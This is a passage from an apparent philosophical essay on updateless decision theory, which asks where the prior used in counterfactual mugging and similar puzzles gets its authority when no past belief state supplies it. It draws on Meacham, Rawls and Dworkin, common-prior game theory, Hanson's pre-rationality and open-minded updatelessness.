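She might give that world weight because she cares about it. Let *k* be how much she values a dollar in the heads world compared with a dollar in her own. If Omega predicts perfectly, paying is worth *k* × $10,000 − $100, which is positive when *k* is above 1/100. She can calculate this without ever having held an earlier position, because *k* describes what she cares about now. The prior for a fair coin corresponds to *k* = 1, which means she cares equally about both worlds.

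This reason therefore survives when the agent is born into the problem, as *Disentangling* says, if two conditions hold. First, she must be confident enough that a world exists in which the coin landed the other way. If she cares equally about all real worlds and gives the heads world a 5 per cent chance of being real, then *k* is 0.05 and she pays. Second, her decision theory must count the link between her choice and what happens in that world. EDT does, but orthodox CDT doesn't, because handing over $100 here causes nothing in a separate world.

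Dai points out in a comment on Schmied's post that his original proposal for updatelessness openly assumed a decision-maker who cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures. He suggests that if all possible worlds exist, it is unclear why an agent should leave the ones she doesn't observe out of her calculations. (It is much harder to care about a world where pi has a different digit.) Schmied thinks that caring about other worlds without believing in them is only a formal trick, since people don't care about things that seem unreal to them at a gut level. He may be overgeneralizing, because it can matter a great deal to someone that a friend would have helped her if she had needed it. But she mostly cares about what the friend is actually like, and it would be odd for her to pay $100 so that the friend could receive $10,000 in a world that never existed.

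Accepting this reason changes the role of the reference position, which now represents the agent's values. Two agents can care about the heads world to different degrees without either being mistaken, and nothing we learn about what someone once believed could settle which of them should pay.

### Being in the simulation

The agent might instead reason that if Omega predicts her choice by simulating her hearing that the coin landed tails, she may be the simulation. Let *s* be the probability she gives to this. Paying wins the real agent $10,000 if she is simulated and costs her $100 if she is real. If she cares about the real agent as much as about herself, paying is better when *s* is above 1/101. Even a follower of CDT can accept this, since the simulation's answer causes Omega to hand over the money.

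Supposing that the agent might be a simulation works for agents born into the problem, but only because it removes the need for a reference position. The agent is then not certain that the coin landed tails, so she can use her present beliefs. The supposition also changes the problem slightly, because Omega is supposed to be honest but now tells a simulated person something false.

*Disentangling* raises further difficulties. A coarse simulation of a complex agent might not give the same answers as the agent. Omega could also simulate someone who reasons exactly as the agent does but wants other things. If the real agent wants paperclips and the simulated one wants staplers, neither cares about enriching the other, although Omega still learns how that kind of reasoner would choose. Some theories of what to believe about one's own place in the world also lead followers of CDT or EDT to accept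 bets that guarantee a loss.

A predictor such as Omega could be right 60 per cent of the time without simulating anyone, just by reading the agent's old letters. In the version with a digit of pi, paying such a predictor is still the better policy from a reference position that gives "even" a probability of one-half. But an agent who is sure that Omega only read her letters knows that she is not a simulation, so the possibility of being one gives her no reason to pay.

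### Arguing by elimination

People also arrive at UDT by eliminating the alternatives. They reject CDT because its followers take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, then reject EDT over some other puzzle, and continue until one theory remains. An agent born into a logical counterfactual mugging refuses to pay under every updateful theory discussed in *Disentangling*, and also under Son of X. Whether that counts against these theories depends on whether refusing is a loss. It looks like a loss when judged from before anyone knew the digit, but the agent who knows the digit can reply that no world exists in which Omega pays her, so she wins by keeping the $1,000.

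The way the argument scores the theories therefore assumes that the earlier position has authority. A stronger objection, according to the post, is that updateful theories need dubious assumptions about how to reason from one's own existence. But that would at most support UDT in general, without settling which prior to use or how much to forget. An agent could accept this case against updateful theories and then choose a position that gives "even" a probability of one in a million, from which refusing is the better policy.

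### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

A close relative of UDT in academic philosophy needs no commitment. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) begins with an agent who would benefit from being able to bind herself. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and offers them to Eve one by one. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece leaves her slightly better off, so a follower of CDT or EDT takes them all and ends with a total of −9. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had defended these theories by saying that Eve's only trouble is that she cannot bind herself to stop. Meacham replies that an Eve who could bind herself would be in a different situation, and that some decision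 rules let the actual Eve avoid disaster without binding.

His example is cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy, S, assigns an act to every decision problem, where a problem consists of the agent's current beliefs, her current utilities and her options. Let ic be her initial credences, iu her initial utilities, and ic(*w* : S) the probability that ic gives to world *w* on the supposition that she follows S. The value of a strategy is

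Σ ic(*w* : S) · iu(*w*), summed over all *w*,

and she should perform the act that the best strategy picks out. Like the two standard theories, the rule has a causal and an evidential version, depending on how one reads the colon. It is nearly the same formula as UDT's, with initial credences as the prior.

As Meacham describes the rule, the agent should do what she would have bound herself to do, had she been able. He adds that she need never have planned or committed herself to anything, and needs no willpower or foresight. "Would have bound herself" is just a way of describing the calculation, so the rule applies even to an agent born into the problem, whereas Son of X applies only after a commitment.

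People often asked Meacham why anyone should do what looks reasonable by her initial credences when she has better ones now. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by her current beliefs, the questioner has assumed the standard theory, which is what needs to be proved. If it means doing what cohesive decision theory prescribes, an agent who follows that theory is already being reasonable. He would decide which theory is correct by seeing which one gives the intuitively right prescriptions.

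This is a fair reply to someone who treats the word "reasonable" as an argument. But it makes the authority of the initial credences depend on intuitions about cases, and those intuitions do not all favour them. Most people want Eve to stop eating at some point and the hitchhiker to pay. Far fewer want an agent to hand Omega $1,000 because of a digit she learned at school, or to choose the box in which she can see a bomb. Meacham admits that his rule has counterintuitive consequences. Under it, for example, an alcoholic should go to a bar because going there and not drinking would be the best strategy, even though she expects to drink. If intuitions about cases are the only support for the position, it has little authority in the cases where intuitions are divided, and those are mostly the ones where nobody held it.

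Which credences count as initial is not entirely clear. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first beliefs the agent ever had, and asks why we shouldn't use her last ones instead. He prefers her ur-prior, meaning the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence, or the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation. Either would usually be a stipulated position.

He also offers a version for agents who are unsure what their initial credences were. It uses the agent's current utilities to value a policy under each set of credences she might have started with, then averages those values, weighting each by how likely she now thinks that set is. Suppose she thinks two histories are equally likely. In the first, she started out giving "even" a probability of one-half. In the second, her parents' lullaby made her certain of "odd" from the beginning. Paying is worth $499,500 by the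 first set of credences and minus $1,000 by the second, so it averages $249,250. Paying remains the better policy as long as she gives the first history a probability above 2/1001.

### A contract that nobody signed

The argument "you would have agreed to this before the toss" resembles one in political philosophy. In John Rawls's theory of justice, fair principles are those that people would choose in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides their class, race, sex, talents and values. Nobody has ever been in this position. Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), objects that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". An actual agreement is a reason to hold people to its terms even if they misjudged their interests when they made it, but the fact that they would have agreed is not.

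Dworkin imagines a man who, on Monday, doesn't know what his painting is worth and would gladly sell it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. He was lucky that nobody asked on Monday, but it would still be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Dworkin distinguishes antecedent interest, which depends on what a person knows when he chooses, from actual interest, which depends on how things turn out. Before a race, it may be in someone's antecedent interest to sell his ticket on a longshot for twice what he paid. That does not entitle anyone to take the ticket for that price when the longshot is about to win.

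Paying Omega was in the agent's antecedent interest, but only relative to a state of knowledge she was never in. Omega is like an insurer that writes to her in January, after a year without a fire, to ask for last year's premium. The insurer explains that if her house had burned down, it would have rebuilt it, provided it predicted that she would pay this bill. She might admit that she would have bought the policy and still refuse to pay.

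Dworkin accepts some appeals to what someone would have said. A doctor may give a transfusion to an unconscious man who would have consented, because the man's will was inclined that way at the time and in the circumstances of the decision. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, Omega can ask the agent, and her present will is to keep the money. Dworkin also describes a poker game in which the players find, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One of them says that everybody would have agreed beforehand to throw such a hand in. Dworkin thinks this is really a way of saying that throwing it in is so obviously fair that only someone about to win would object. The imagined agreement draws attention to this argument about fairness, which has to be sound without it. Clayton (2015) notes in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning* that Dworkin used hypothetical reasoning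 in his own account of justice, so he can hardly have thought it worthless.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls meant the hypothetical agreement as a device for discovery, "to help us work out what we now think". He did not claim that it binds anyone. He later called the original position a device of representation, whose limits on knowledge stand for conditions that people already accept, or would accept after reflection, on what may count as a reason for a principle of justice. Anyone can enter the original position at any time by reasoning within those limits, much as a judge can disregard evidence she has heard.

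If the reference position represents limits that an updateless agent now accepts on her own reasoning, it doesn't matter that nobody ever held it. She isn't deferring to someone else, so she doesn't need to show that such a person existed. This resolves part of the difficulty for updateless agents.

She does need to accept the limits, and here the comparison with justice is weaker. Rawls can explain why the parties should not know their race or wealth. The people in John Locke's social contract knew such things about themselves, and Rawls thought this was why it could end in a state where only men with enough property had the vote. Wealth is a bad reason for giving someone more political rights than others. But the digit of pi is an excellent reason for refusing Omega, since it settles whether paying can gain the agent anything, and she can use it without wronging anyone or biasing a constitution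 in her favor.

Dworkin's dilemma about the veil also applies to updateless decision theory. If principles that favour the talented are obviously unfair, Rawls can rule them out without the original position. If they are not obviously unfair, he can't justify the veil as a way of excluding them. Likewise, an agent who is already convinced that she should pay Omega does not need to consult an imaginary position, and an agent who is not convinced can ask why she should ignore the digit.

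She might also reach the limits by starting from her confidence that the hitchhiker should pay. Suppose she thinks the reason is that one should judge a policy across all the situations it covers, including those that can no longer happen. Then she has accepted a general limit, which she can apply to cases that puzzle her, like the mugging. Rawls hoped people would use the original position this way. The limit would give her a reason to pay Omega, but only as strong as her confidence that it correctly explains why the hitchhiker should pay. She could instead explain the payment by a plan actually made in the desert, or by gratitude, and neither explanation extends to a position nobody held.

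### If only the present counts

A more radical objection applies even to positions that somebody did hold. On the time-slice view of rationality, what it is rational for a person to believe or do at a given time depends only on her mental states at that time. Her earlier selves have no more authority over her than other people do. She may use their beliefs as evidence, as she might a friend's. But she knows more now than she did before the toss, so it is hard to see why her earlier self should overrule her.

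Bayesians often answer that people whose beliefs fail to fit together over time face bad consequences, such as accepting sets of bets that are sure to lose. *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, by Easwaran and Stern, discusses David Christensen's reply. He points out that groups of people whose beliefs do not fit together face bad consequences too, yet no general rule of rationality requires one person's beliefs to cohere with another's. Easwaran and Stern agree that there is no general pressure to cohere over time, but argue that there is such pressure in particular cases. Even if the hitchhiker's case is one of them, that would not help the agent who was sure of the digit before she heard of Omega. Coherence over time relates an earlier state of mind to a later one, and the reference position for her game was never an earlier state of hers, so there is nothing for her present state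 to cohere with.

The time-slice view undermines the argument from loyalty, but it also makes an unheld position no worse than a held one. If the hitchhiker's beliefs from an hour ago get no authority from having been hers, then the agent facing Omega can't dismiss a position just because she never held it. Either agent needs a reason, based on her present attitudes, to judge policies from the position in question. Rawls's reply offers the right kind of reason because it appeals to what people now accept, and so does concern for other worlds. Meacham designed his averaging rule to depend only on the agent's current credences, utilities and options. A time-slice theorist can still think that rule mistaken, but can't object that it binds an agent to her past attitudes.

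### Something the agent shares with her other selves

If the position's authority has to come from the present, perhaps the agent partly occupies it now. Soares distinguishes a person from her decision algorithm, the much smaller procedure she uses to settle simple choices. He illustrates this with two people in a stag hunt, a game in which each does best by hunting stag if the other does too. Both recognise the game and do the same short calculation, so they choose alike, although neither controls the other. A predictor that couldn't foresee what a person would draw on a whiteboard could still know whether she would take one box in Newcomb's problem, because that depends only on the small procedure.

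On this reading, the reference position contains whatever the agent shares with all her counterfactual versions. The agent who sees tails and the one who would have seen heads have the same values, understanding of the game and way of choosing, but different information about the coin. Judging from the reference position means leaving out that information. The position is part of each version's state of mind, so no one ever had to hold it as a complete state of mind.

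But a shared algorithm need not be updateless. Two followers of CDT facing copies of Newcomb's problem also share a procedure, and both take both boxes. The version of an agent who saw heads and the version who saw tails could share the rule "update on everything, then maximise", under which the one who saw tails keeps her $100. To conclude that she should pay, one has to judge the shared procedure by its results in every situation where it runs, which requires a weight for each situation. These weights are the prior again, and sharing a procedure doesn't supply them. Soares also concedes that someone still torn between theories brings much more of her whole self to a choice. For her, the shared part may be small and hard to describe.

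A variant treats this "updateless core" as a separate agent whom the others agree to follow. When the agent forgets something, she imagines a more ignorant adviser and chooses whether to follow that adviser's policy. She must base this choice on what the adviser is like, without first looking at what the adviser would tell her to do. Otherwise she could choose whichever adviser lets her keep the money. The adviser can lack a great deal, perhaps even some of the agent's preferences, as long as the agent would still think it a good idea to follow the adviser and the adviser can still work out a policy.

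Nesov gives a more detailed version in a comment on *Disentangling*. Agent O knows that the hundredth digit of pi is odd, a hypothetical agent E knows that it is even, and agent U does not know which. From O's point of view, a sane E cannot exist, so O seems to have no reason to bargain with her. But U has to take E seriously, because for all U knows the digit is even. O has reason to take U seriously, and so comes to care about E's position through U. Nesov would have agents make many limited agreements of this kind instead of deriving everything from one global policy "of mysterious origin".

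O could benefit from following U's policy if Omega added a second game to its usual one, with odd and even swapped. O loses $1,000 in the first game if she pays, but she wins $1,000,000 in the second if Omega predicts that she would have paid had the digit been even. She would like E to pay while she refuses, but that can't happen if both follow U's policy, because U treats the two games alike. Both pay, and O ends up $999,000 better off than if both had refused, which is a gain judged by her own goals and with the digit known.

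With only the first game, the agreement benefits only E. U's approval of it gives O no reason to keep it unless she cares about U for some other reason. She might if she used to be U, or if she thinks that people like U exist elsewhere and face similar choices. The lullaby child was never U, so the first reason doesn't apply. Nesov calls U's role mediation, and a mediator usually has some standing with both sides before the talks begin.

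Meacham's formula for coordinating all possible agents assigns each one a strategy and evaluates the whole assignment by an objective ur-prior, partly to avoid choosing whose prior to use. Nesov's smaller agreements don't need a single prior that suits everybody, but O still has to decide which U to deal with. Two candidates for U can be equally ignorant of the digit and still favour opposite policies, and O may not choose between them based on what they tell her to do.

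## Choosing the prior when no past belief state supplies it

Neither the lullaby child, who was always certain of the 9, nor an agent who had never thought of Omega before today has an old belief state to draw on. If either is to judge policies from a position that includes Omega's plan but not the digit, someone has to choose that position's probabilities. The choice needn't be very precise when Omega asks for $1,000 and would have given $1,000,000, since any probability of "even" above 1/1001 favours paying. It has to be more precise in the coin version once the agent takes No-mega seriously, because the better policy then depends on how likely she thinks No-mega is, and few people have ever held an opinion about that.

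### Ur-priors

Bayesians have their own reasons for wanting probabilities that nobody held. On the usual rule, an agent who learns something conditions the beliefs she had a moment ago, which leaves her no way to correct an old mistake or to lose evidence. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* (2016), examines a different rule. At any time, the agent's credences should equal an ur-prior, up, conditioned on the evidence E that she has at that time:

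cr(*x*) = up(*x* | E).

If an agent learns that a fair coin landed heads and later loses that evidence, her credence in heads returns to one-half, because her total evidence E no longer includes the result. An updateless agent can use the same formula by removing the digit and all its traces from E while keeping the set-up, much as in Skyrms's method of subtraction. To do this she needs to know what her ur-prior, up, is, and Meacham compares several answers.

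An agent's first credences can't always serve as the prior, because some agents have none, such as an immortal who has always existed, and others start out incoherent. Meacham gives a more telling case, a robot that comes into existence with a piece of evidence already in its memory. If someone later erases that memory, the rule still prescribes the beliefs the robot had before the erasure, since its first credences had the evidence built in. The lullaby child is much like this robot, and conditioning her first credences on less evidence does not bring "even" back.

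An ur-prior might instead be any function that yields the agent's beliefs at every moment when conditioned on her evidence at that moment. This definition adds nothing to ordinary Bayesian commitments, but it does not settle the prior probability that the digit is even. The lullaby child's evidence has included the digit, which is odd, all her life. Suppose one function gives "even" a probability of one-half and another gives it one in a million, but the two agree about everything conditional on "odd". Both produce the same beliefs at every moment, so both count as her ur-prior.

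We could also imagine a person with no evidence and ask what she ought to believe. Meacham does not treat this as a separate reading, since his rule already implies that someone with no evidence should have the ur-prior as her credences, however we interpret the ur-prior. Such a person may also be impossible. On David Lewis's account, a person's evidence depends on her present experiences and memories, so everybody always has some.

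Meacham thinks the most promising idea is that an ur-prior records the agent's evidential standards, meaning roughly how plausible she finds things apart from her evidence. Her standards might consist of dispositions to form beliefs, opinions about what one should believe on given evidence, or intentions. They can cover evidence nobody has ever had, just as a postal tariff can list the charge for sending a twenty-kilo parcel to Fiji even if nobody has ever sent one. For example, they can settle how probable "even" is on evidence that includes Omega's plan but nothing about the digit. The lullaby child may well have such standards. If asked how probable it is that the trillionth decimal of pi is even, she would probably say one-half, and she presumably thinks that someone who had never heard the lullaby should say the same about the fifth.

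On every version Meacham considers, though, the standards depend on the agent's mental state at the time. This should please anyone who thinks that only the present matters to rationality, but it also means that the standards can change, and Meacham gives no rule for how they should. With Omega in front of her, the agent might start to find "even" inherently implausible, at one in a million, say. The position would then favour refusing. The bare form of the rule permits this. Meacham prefers a form that first replaces her standards with the closest set that meets further norms of rationality. As he admits, that requires a measure of closeness, which nobody has supplied, and two sets may be equally close.

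### Indifference and simplicity

An agent with no settled standards on a question can use a general rule to assign prior probabilities. The principle of indifference gives each possibility equal probability when no evidence favours one over another. A simplicity rule gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. In the usual formal version, each extra binary digit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves its weight.

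These rules can recommend opposite policies. An agent who has no evidence about whether she will meet Omega or No-mega gives each one-half under indifference. A policy of paying is then worth $2,475 and a policy of refusing $5,000, so she should refuse. But No-mega's rule is to reward people who would have refused Omega, and it is hard to describe that without first describing Omega's offer. If the addition costs just two binary digits, No-mega gets a quarter of Omega's weight, and its probability is 1/5. Paying is now worth $3,960 and refusing $2,000. (With only one extra digit, No-mega's probability is 1/3, and refusing still wins by about $33.)

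Indifference depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. If she distinguishes an Omega that tosses pennies, one that tosses dimes and one that tosses quarters, No-mega becomes one possibility in four, and she should pay after all. Simplicity depends on the language used for the descriptions, since a language with a short word for No-mega's rule and none for Omega's would reverse the order. People who use simplicity to make predictions can often ignore this, because enough evidence will outweigh a difference of a few binary digits. But an updateless agent never conditions her prior on evidence, so the difference stays in every trade-off she makes between worlds.

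### A prior stage that never took place

Game theorists have also debated a prior that nobody held. Their common prior assumption is that people's differing probabilities all come from one shared distribution, which each person has conditioned on her own information. Robert Aumann relied on it in 1987 to argue that Bayesian players end up in equilibrium. The assumption has a clear meaning for card players, who were in the same position before the deal. Often, though, there was no such earlier position. The theorist starts with people who already have opinions about the world, about each other's opinions, and so on, and then constructs a set of possible states to represent these opinions.

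Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, argues that neither way of reading such a model supports Aumann. If the states merely represent people's present opinions, the prior stage is meaningless, and so is the claim that everybody had the same beliefs then. If the model describes a real earlier stage, Gul thinks it is no longer Bayesian in spirit. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, quote an earlier draft of Gul's comment, which says that "we do not know what it is that we would be accepting". They also quote a similar complaint by Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, about theorists who read too much into states they made up.

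Aumann replied in the same year that the common prior assumption expresses the idea that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* cites this passage as typical of him. Read this way, the assumption is a norm for people as they are now, and the prior stage is a device for stating it, much as Rawls's original position is a device for stating limits on reasons.

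This reading is stronger because one can tell from people's present beliefs whether they meet the norm. Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, starts from an agent's types, the belief states she has in the various possible states of the world. Her priors are the mixtures of her types. A common prior is a distribution that is, for every agent, a mixture of that agent's types. Yossi Feinberg and, independently, Stephen Morris connected this with betting. With finitely many states, people share a common prior exactly when there is no bet that all of them would expect to gain from, whichever state they were in.

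Gul's own example, as Bonanno and Nehring present it, shows how this works. It involves two people, here called Ann and Bob. Ann knows whether it is raining. Bob doesn't, and his probability for rain is either 0.4 or 0.5. Ann considers these two values equally likely whether or not it is raining, and both of them know all this about each other. A ticket pays the following amounts, which are Bonanno and Nehring's figures multiplied by 100.

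| | Bob's probability for rain is 0.4 | Bob's probability for rain is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | $0 | $22 |
| No rain | $20 | $2 |

Ann averages across a row and values the ticket at $11, whether or not it is raining. Bob averages down a column with his own probabilities and values it at $12 in either case. If Ann sells it to him for $11.50, each expects to gain 50 cents and knows that the other expects the same. So we can tell that they have no common prior without imagining an earlier Ann and Bob who knew nothing. Bonanno and Nehring treat the absence of such open disagreements as the basic idea and the common prior as a mathematical way of representing it. The link with betting has limits, since *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States* describes infinite cases in which agents who could not agree to a trade beforehand will agree to it once they have their information.

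An updateless agent generally can't recover her own missing prior in the same way, because the example depends on comparing two people. A single person's set of mixtures is never empty, so she always has a prior, and if she has more than one type, she has infinitely many. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) gives an example with five states, in which a player will learn only whether the true state is among the first three or the last two. She could start with a prior of 1/5 for every state, or with 1/6 for each of the first three and 1/4 for each of the last two. Both priors lead to equal probabilities within whichever group she learns, so nobody could tell from her later behavior which one she started with.

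In the mugging, the agent's types are her beliefs on learning that the digit is odd and her beliefs on learning that it is even. Her present beliefs supply neither the second type nor the proportions of the mixture, which is the same problem she had when she tried to forget the digit. In Gul's example, the other states came from Ann's and Bob's present uncertainty about the weather and about each other. The agent in the mugging is certain that the digit is odd, so she has no uncertainty that would generate a state in which it is even. If we construct her prior only from what she believes today, we get today's beliefs back, and she refuses to pay.

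The result does constrain her, because Hellman and Pintér prove that a proposed prior exposes an agent to a sure loss exactly when it is not a mixture of her types. Suppose she would be 99% confident that Omega is honest after learning either digit, but the proposed prior makes her only 50% confident. By that prior, she would sell for $60 a ticket that pays $100 if Omega is honest. After learning the digit, she would buy it back for $98, losing $38 whatever the digit was. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, reaches a related result by a different method. A shift from a prior to a set of later belief states can be represented as conditioning if and only if they satisfy a general form of the reflection principle, by which present beliefs should match the beliefs one expects to have later. So whoever specifies a position should check that it agrees with anything the agent would believe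 whatever the outcome. This check rules out some candidates but does not constrain the probability of the outcome itself.

Bonanno and Nehring also apply their condition to a person with imperfect memory, who has no well-defined prior to update. They treat her earlier and later selves as different people, who are consistent if they do not openly disagree the way Ann and Bob do. This could show that a single prior might account for everything she has believed over the years, but more than one prior could still fit.

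### How the agent came by her prior

Suppose that the agent does have a definite prior. She may still wonder whether she should trust it, given where it came from. In 2006 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a condition for this, which he called pre-rationality. The agent should have a pre-prior, a distribution that covers ordinary facts and also the process that gave people their priors. Her actual prior should equal the pre-prior conditioned on the way that process turned out:

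pre(*x* | the process gave her the prior *p*) = *p*(*x*).

Suppose that Omega has not said how it weighted its coin, and that people's first guess about such coins depends on a gene. Those who inherit the gene start with a probability of 1/2 for heads, and those who don't start with 1/1,000. The agent's parents let chance decide whether she got the gene, and she did not. By her prior, a policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $10 − $99.90, a loss of $89.90. A sister who inherited the gene would value the same policy at $4,950.

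To be pre-rational, the agent must think that heads is 500 times more likely if she has the gene than if she lacks it. Hardly anyone thinks that genes are evidence about Omega's coin. If she thinks the gene is irrelevant to the coin, her pre-prior must give heads the same probability whether or not she has it, so she is not pre-rational.

It is less clear what she should do about it. She could keep the 1/1,000 and persuade herself that the gene tracks Omega's coins, which would be consistent but absurd. Or she could keep her sensible view of genes and give up the 1/1,000, but then she needs a replacement. Her sister's one-half is no better founded than her own number. Their average, 0.2505, would treat the sisters alike, but so would any other number they both adopted. Conditioning on the gene won't help, because under her prior the gene has no bearing on the coin, so learning about it leaves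 her at 1/1,000. She has to replace her prior for a reason that comes from outside it. A pre-prior might guide her, but it would represent a position from before she had any beliefs, and nobody has held that position either.

Pre-rationality is still a useful check because it exposes agents whose priors are inconsistent with their own account of where those priors came from. But any prior will pass under some pre-prior, if one is willing to believe strange enough things about how people get their beliefs.

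### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

The agent who had never conceived of Omega can't rely on a prior she once had or a mixture of her types, because none of these covers that possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), propose that when she conceives of a new possibility, she should adopt the prior she now thinks she should have had at the outset, had she been aware of everything she is aware of now. She then follows whichever policy looks best under that prior, among those that fit what she has already done. They call such an agent open-mindedly updateless. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to her old plan. This may not be feasible, since she might discover a rule of the game that makes the planned act impossible.

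Nobody has held the reference position here, because it combines the agent's early ignorance of the facts with her later grasp of what is possible. Macé and colleagues use a game of Chicken to show how it differs from the position she would reach by ordinary updating. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare. One is a predictor, who moves first and knows the policy of the other driver, Alice. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice would dare even if it dared, and otherwise it dares. A "crazy" predictor always dares. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares, −1 if it dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. Two of her policies matter, and *p*(C) is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

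| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10*p*(C) |
| Swerve when dared | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Always daring is better as long as *p*(C) is below 1/10, and above that she should swerve when dared.

Alice begins the game without having conceived of crazy predictors. She plans always to dare, and fully expects the predictor to swerve. When it dares instead, she realizes that some predictors might do this whatever her policy is. A closed-minded Alice dares anyway. An updateful Alice reasons that a normal predictor would have foreseen her daring and swerved, so this one must be crazy, and she swerves. An open-minded Alice works out what *p*(C) should have been before the game began, without using the predictor's move as evidence. If she applies the principle of indifference, she settles on 1/2, which makes always daring worth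 −5, and she swerves. Macé and colleagues call this unrealistic, and suggest that she might think instead about the evolutionary processes that could have shaped her opponents. If she does this and arrives at 1/20, always daring is worth −0.5, so she dares. She then still faces the hard part of being updateless, because she has to dare against a predictor that she has every reason to think is crazy.

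It also lets opponents take advantage of her. Suppose that *p*(C) is above 1/10 and the predictor is in fact normal. It foresees that if it dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors for the first time and swerve. So it dares, and she gets −1, although always daring would have got her 0. Macé and colleagues call such an agent exploitable. They define an alternative agent who revises her policy after awareness growth unless doing so would make her exploitable, in which case she keeps a policy she accepted before. This Alice always dares. Normal predictors foresee this and leave her alone, but by the prior she now thinks she should have had, her policy is worth −10*p*(C), which at *p*(C) = 1/2 is five times worse than swerving when dared. When *p*(C) is above 1/10, no policy in this game is both optimal and unexploitable, because only always daring is unexploitable.

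Macé and colleagues prefer the optimal version, and they seem right about this game. An Alice who had known about crazy predictors from the start, with the same *p*(C), would also have chosen to swerve when dared, and normal predictors would have exploited her in the same way. She would have knowingly accepted this to protect herself against a crash. The exploitation is more worrying if opponents can choose what she becomes aware of, since they might invent outlandish strategies just to make her think of them. This is one way that agents end up racing each other to commit first. How much she loses depends on how easily opponents can change the prior she thinks she should have had. If an opponent can raise *p*(C) from 1/20 to 1/5 merely by doing something weird, her standards for setting priors were probably not very good.

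### What should stay fixed when awareness grows

Macé and colleagues leave open how to arrive at the revised prior. One popular constraint is Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's reverse Bayesianism. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, the ratio between her probabilities for any two incompatible propositions she already knew of should stay the same, so those probabilities all shrink by the same factor. The rule doesn't directly limit how much probability the new possibility gets, so Alice can satisfy it with *p*(C) at 1/20 or at 1/2, although these lead to opposite policies.

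Anna Mahtani, and Katie Steele with Orri Stefánsson, argue that reverse Bayesianism is wrong even about the ratios, because a new possibility can be evidence about how the old ones compare. Suppose the agent gives Omega probability 0.8 and No-mega 0.2, based on what travellers have told her. Then it occurs to her that a hoaxer might pose as Omega, collect $100 when the coin lands tails, and never reward anyone. She gives this 0.5. Reverse Bayesianism would leave Omega at 0.4 and No-mega at 0.1, so paying would be worth $1,955 and refusing $1,000. But the possibility of a hoaxer casts doubt only on the stories about Omega. If the whole 0.5 comes out of Omega's share, Omega has 0.3 and No-mega keeps 0.2. Paying is then worth $1,460 and refusing $2,000, so refusing becomes the better policy.

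A defender of the rule about ratios could answer that the agent's old belief was about "a being that calls itself Omega". The true Omega and the hoaxer together still have probability 0.8, four times No-mega's, so the ratio has not changed. This is a fair answer, but the agent must understand something about hoaxers to see which old belief the new possibility divides. Once she understands that, she knows how to spread her probabilities, and the rule adds little.

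### Staying open about the prior itself

Macé and colleagues would like to let agents revise their priors when they discover better principles for setting them, though they are unsure that such principles exist. Abram Demski went further in a 2024 defence of open-mindedness. He imagines designers who know exactly what humans value and want an AI system that follows UDT to have the human prior as well. They have narrowed it down to two candidates. One is so bad that a system acting on a fifty-fifty mixture of the two would cause a catastrophe, as judged by the other. Demski thinks the designers would surely want the system to find out which candidate was right and use that one, which means being updateful about this question. People are in much the same position, since they are still working out which prior they themselves endorse.

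It is difficult to let an agent revise its prior through reflection without also letting it update on ordinary evidence. An agent who learns that the digit is odd, and then claims that the right prior always gave "even" almost no probability, has updated and called it reflection. Macé and colleagues can draw a boundary, at least in principle, because conceiving of a possibility is different from getting evidence about it. Demski thinks that some condition must separate the questions on which an agent should update from those on which it should not, but he does not claim to have found it.

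Demski motivates the search with a counterfactual mugging that never ends. Every week, Omega asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week to an agent who would have kept paying on tails. By the usual expected-value calculation, if paying once is worthwhile, so is paying forever. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people who were happy to pay at first would feel like fools. One remedy he considers is to have the agent judge policies at time *t* by the beliefs she had at some earlier time *f*(*t*), which also increases without limit. She pays at first and eventually stops. This reference position is attractive because she really did hold it, if she updated properly along the way. Demski offers the idea as an illustration and does not insist on it as a norm. It also does not help the lullaby child, who has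 no earlier state of ignorance from which to judge policies.

In his other remedy, the agent treats the branches as parties to a bargain. She chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains, as in the Nash bargaining solution, instead of adding up utilities with fixed weights. Demski later developed this into geometric UDT, named after the geometric average that replaces the ordinary one. In his example, Omega will ask five times, and the agent has $500. If she pays *k* times, she ends up with $500 + $10,000*k* on heads and $500 − $100*k* on tails. The sum is greatest when she pays all five times, but the product is greatest at *k* = 2, where it is 20,500 × 300 = 6,150,000, just ahead of 6,100,000 at *k* = 3.

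The bargain also yields a prior of sorts. If she could pay fractions of $100, the product would peak at *k* = 2.475. Paying slightly more or less would leave an ordinary weighted sum unchanged only if heads had a weight of 1/101, the weight at which losing $100 on tails cancels gaining $10,000 on heads. So the bargain treats a fair coin as if it almost always landed tails, because at the peak an extra dollar raises the product far more in the poorer tails branch than in the richer heads branch.

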